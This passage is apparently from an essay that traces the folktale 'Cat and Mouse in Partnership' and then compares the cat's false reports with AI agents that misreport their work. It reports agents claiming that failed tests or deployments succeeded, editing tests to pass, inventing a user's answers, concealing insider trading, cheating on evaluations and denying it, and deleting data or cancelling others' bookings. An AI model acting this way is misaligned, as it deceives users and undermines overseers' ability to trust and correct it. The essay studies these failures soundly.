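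She infers from this silence that the tale is fairly recent, and from the christening that it must be later than the spread of Christianity. The second argument dates only the christening, not the rest of the tale. In a Kabyle version from North Africa, the thief says he is going to a wedding. In an Evenk version from Siberia, a fox eats a bear's flour in a boat while the bear rows. Whenever the bear asks whether to stop, the fox tells him the river they are passing is called Begun, or Half-Eaten, or something similar. Tellers could evidently replace the christening without losing the joke, so an older version may have used something else.

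The number of recorded versions doesn't settle the tale's origin either. Aarne and Thompson list 77 from Latvia, 50 from France, 48 from Finland, 41 from Germany and 16 from Ireland. They also list 27 from the French-speaking tradition of North America and 20 from the West Indies. Denmark has only two, although one might expect it to be near the top if the tale had a northern Germanic origin.

These figures partly show where collectors worked. An archive supplied 39 of the 41 German versions. Jacobs reports that Krohn referred to 708 variants of the fox-and-bear episodes, and that 362 of them were in the collections of a single Finnish society. *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition* (Uther 2024), which introduces the current index, reprints Uther's explanation for dropping such counts. He says that compilers used different criteria, that recent retellings from printed books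 could inflate the totals, and that the figures were "arbitrary and questionable". He also names Denmark as a country the old index had neglected. Denmark's two versions are therefore weak evidence against Thompson, and Latvia's 77 would be weak evidence for a Latvian origin.

### The hen who had no story

The Grimms' note on the tale, in Hunt's translation of *Household Tales*, mentions other pairs of animals, including a fox and a cock with a honey-pot, and a Pomeranian cock and hen whose third child is called Upside-down. The name, Hunt explains, comes from villagers turning over their empty cups when they drank tea together. The note also cites the Norwegian bear and fox, but gives only the children's names and omits the greased bear.

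The tale's most interesting variant comes from Hesse, where the brothers found their own version. A cock and a hen find a precious stone in the dirt, sell it to a jeweller, and buy a pot of grease, which they put on a shelf for the winter. The hen secretly empties it. When the cock finds out, he furiously pecks her to death, then buries her with great remorse.

In this version the cock kills the hen who robbed him, probably because he is stronger. Jacobs describes the fox and bear tales as a contest between the sly animal and the strong one. A fox who has robbed a bear has good reason to fear being killed too, so he needs the bear to accept the greasy snout as proof. The hen has no such trick and dies, while the cat doesn't need one because she is stronger than her partner. The Scottish tale fits this explanation badly, because a fox who can string up a wolf by the hind legs has little need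 to trick him with butter.

That fox does benefit later, however. The next morning he and the wolf rent a piece of land together. He lets the wolf choose between roots and tops, and the wolf takes the roots of the oats one year and the tops of the potatoes the next. The wolf eventually steals the fox's potatoes, becoming the thief the fox had called him. The fox then sends him to read a name on a mare's hoof, and she kicks his head off.

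The Grimms' cat might also have kept her partner, since she threatens to eat the mouse only if the mouse says another word. She never blames anyone else for taking the fat.

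## Comparing the cat with AI agents that misreport their work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and then reports the result. Its user is often in the mouse's position, because the agent works out of sight and the user may read only the final summary. No published work on AI seems to apply "Cat and Mouse in Partnership" this way, so the comparison is new and needs to be tested against what agents do.

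### Genies and the cat

Writers on AI more often borrow stories about wishes. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) begin *AIs as Modern Genies* with recent incidents. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier compare such agents to the power that turned King Midas's food to gold and to the enchanted broom that fetches water until the house floods. In both stories, someone gets what they asked for and regrets it. The paper proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant.

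The cat's fault is different because she understood the agreement about the pot. In the 1857 version she even proposed it, so the mouse could not have saved the fat by wording it better. The mouse also finds out later than Midas, who learns his mistake at his next meal, because the cat's reports hide the theft until winter. Among Raghavan and Schneier's examples, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes closest to making a false report when it warns its crew about a faulty part that turns out to work, but they cite HAL for its irreconcilable objectives.

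An agent can fail in both ways at once. Raghavan and Schneier imagine a user telling a coding agent to make some software pass its tests. The agent edits the tests so that they no longer fail, which satisfies the request as worded. If it then reports that all tests pass, the statement is true but misleading, much like the cat's "All went off well."

### Counting false reports

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. In 22.58% of these, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, the agent claimed that an upload, test run or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message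 showed that it hadn't.

The study counts an episode only if the developer noticed the problem and complained. The cat's three reports would not have qualified until the mouse found the pot empty. The study therefore misses any false reports that nobody caught, and their number is unknown.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, so the larger share doesn't mean that agents misreported more often. The increase in share is statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for sessions in code editors or on the command line alone. Misreporting makes up more of the episodes on the command line (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors), and the command-line sessions come mostly from late in the period, so the changing mix of sessions may explain part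 of the increase.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examines 8,600 sessions instead of relying on complaints. The sessions came from the AI research lab's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers. A language model compared what each agent told its user with what the agent's tools had returned. It recorded "overselling" if a reasonable user who read only the agent's prose would get a materially wrong picture, even though the agent had accurate information available. A second model then argued against every case the first had rated severe. Severe cases, which involved serious consequences or flagrant conduct such as inventing results, appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

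This figure is compatible with the much larger one because Tang and colleagues give a share of known breakdowns, whereas Transluce gives a share of all sessions and counts only the worst cases. As a rate across all sessions, Tang and colleagues found about 18 misreports per 100 sessions, ranging from trivial to grave, with some sessions containing several. The two studies are not fully independent evidence because they overlap, with SWE-chat supplying more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

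One of Transluce's severe cases comes close to the cat's invention of a christening. An agent had to interview its user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty replies. The agent recorded specific choices anyway and summarized them as the user's decisions. The user asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from. The record could also have misled anyone who consulted it later, like the butter that the fox smears on the bear.

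Even here the likeness is imperfect. The cat knows that she has no cousin, whereas after each empty reply the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen something, the same falsehood that appeared in its report.

A milder case has no counterpart in the tale. An agent added a link to a website's menu, saw the new version go live, and listed the link under "Verified working". It had good reason to think the link was there, but it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. Transluce counts this as overselling but calls it a close decision.

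### A test with a broken tool

Researchers studying real sessions have to reconstruct what happened, but in a laboratory test they can set the facts in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a simple test of this kind. OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. OpenAI published these rates in late September, after slightly revising its tests. At the launch early that month, it had reported only a tenfold difference between the two models. Both results show an improvement, but its size is less certain.

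In a second test, OpenAI looked for false claims in coding tasks, such as reports of actions the model never took or checks it never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose these tasks because they tend to provoke dishonest reports. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such behaviour. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not have seen a 77.8% failure rate in ordinary work.

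OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. The model failed to mention the broken search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases. Longer time budgets didn't make its reports noticeably worse, at least in this test.

Anthropic likewise reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. Both companies were assessing their own products, but the improvement they reported is consistent with the falling rate of complaints in Tang and colleagues' sessions. Those complaints came from developers who had no models to sell.

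### Appetite, error and reward

The cat's only motive throughout is to keep eating the fat. An agent that reports unfinished work as finished has no such obvious motive. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log in about 48% of the misreports. The causes they did assign are also somewhat uncertain, because their two human reviewers agreed on causes only 65% of the time.

Some false reports are mistakes, as when an agent misreads a test log. Others may come from training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Tang and colleagues suggest that current scoring may favour working code and answers that look complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They offer this as one explanation of the trends they found, but did not test it.

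A small calculation shows how scoring could produce false reports without any wish to deceive. Suppose that an agent has failed at a task. It scores *h* points if it admits this and 1 point if it claims success and the grader believes it. The grader checks a claim with probability *r*, and a false claim that the grader catches scores −*F*. A false claim then earns (1 − *r*) − *rF* on average, so admitting failure scores better when

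*h* > 1 − *r*(1 + *F*).

If the grader checks one claim in five and a caught falsehood scores zero, *h* must be above 0.8. Admitting failure would then earn nearly as much as success, and the agent would have little reason to attempt anything difficult. If the grader checks half the claims and deducts a point for each falsehood it catches, the right-hand side is zero and any credit for an honest admission is enough. Unlike the mouse, a developer can set the penalty. But a penalty doesn't help when the grader can't check the work at all, because *r* is then zero and an admission of failure would have to score more than success.

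OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a large and varied set of examples showing how its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies in real situations. It also changed the data for the first stage of training and the grading during reinforcement learning, so its approach was broader than a penalty for false claims. The results on the two honesty tests are encouraging, but OpenAI changed many things at once, and the comparison can't show which change made the reports more accurate. The search test is also easy to answer honestly, because the model only has to say that the tool didn't work. Honest reporting is harder for an agent that has half finished difficult research, because it first has to judge how much it has achieved.

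### The chimpanzee objection

Comparing an AI agent to the cat implies that the agent means to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns against drawing that kind of conclusion too quickly. It compares research on "scheming", the idea that AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers grew close to their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. They rarely asked how often such a combination would occur by chance.

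The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast for ape language, but he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace considered the possibility that apes weren't using language and simply kept signing until they got the treat.

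An agent's "Done, all tests pass" could have a similarly mundane explanation. If those words scored well in training, the agent may produce them whether or not the tests passed, with no plan to deceive anyone. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's signing to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

A fable makes the problem worse because its narrator can state the motive in advance. Borgards warns that the tale can make betrayal look like part of the betrayer's nature, and this warning applies to AI models too. If misreporting were in their nature, two models from the same company should not differ as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do.

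An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, is the closest thing it has to a narrator. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model managing a simulated share portfolio acted on an insider tip, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit this, and then gave its manager a different account. This looks much more like the cat's behavior than a misread log does. But they note that researchers dispute whether such reasoning reveals what produces a model's answer.

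A model's reasoning may also leave out the relevant act. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined models on hacking exercises with set rules. It counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that was forbidden or outside the task. The cat cheats when she eats the fat and misreports when she describes the christening, and a partner could do either without the other. AISI therefore also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Many had not mentioned the cheating in their reasoning either.

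Some collections of evidence remain open to the chimpanzee objection about anecdotes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, judged that agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond its task and also used some form of deception. But 18 of the 44 come from METR's own tests, where its staff picked the examples they found most interesting, and most of the others come from what AI companies chose to publish. The list can therefore show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. The studies of coding sessions and OpenAI's tests are less open to this objection because they count cases systematically, but they don't measure intent.

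The usual reply is that a false report does harm whatever caused it. If a developer releases broken software because an agent reported passing tests, the software is just as broken whether the agent lied or made a mistake. Transluce took this approach when it told its judging model that the test "is not whether the assistant lied on purpose." AISI likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

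This reply is convincing for a user deciding whether to believe a particular report, but the cause still matters. An agent that misreads logs needs to read them better, while one that learned to sound as if it had finished needs different training. An agent with a settled aim of its own would be a harder problem, because it might report honestly only when it expected somebody to check. The cause also affects how much a user should trust the next report. Once the mouse knows about the fat, she has reason to doubt everything the cat told her, including the declarations of love and friendship. A user who discovers one misread log has much less reason to doubt the rest of the agent's work.

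### Looking in the agent's pot

Users can check a report more easily than the mouse could. She risked her life by going to the church, but a developer can usually rerun a set of tests in minutes at no personal risk. Suppose that believing a false report would waste three hours and that rerunning the tests takes two minutes. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a false report is above 2/180, or about 1.1%. Few users could be confident that an agent's reports are false less often than that.

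The evidence is also in a different place. The cat's reports contained clues to what she had done, whereas an agent's summary may sound ordinary while the evidence against it is in a log that the user never opens. In Transluce's oversold sessions, the session record either contradicted the agent's claim or contained nothing to support it. A user would therefore gain less than the mouse from listening closely to the report, and more from looking at the work.

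METR's list gives some support to this hopeful view. In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the list can include only incidents that somebody discovered, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones.

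Checking can also be slow. If it takes two hours to find out whether a three-hour loss is coming, the threshold rises from 1.1% to 67%, and most users will reasonably take the report on trust. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI agents overselling their work in the author's own use, often on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and sometimes in long runs without supervision. It adds that this way of working probably makes the problem more common and more visible than it is for typical users. AISI is especially concerned about fields such as AI safety research, where it is hard to verify that a model has succeeded.

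For now, developers do much of the checking themselves. Of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, 1,504 visibly showed a problem of some kind being resolved. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of these, and corrected itself in only 2.99%. The method exaggerates this contrast because it leaves out errors that agents corrected before anyone complained. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep up this kind of review as agents take on longer jobs in the background.
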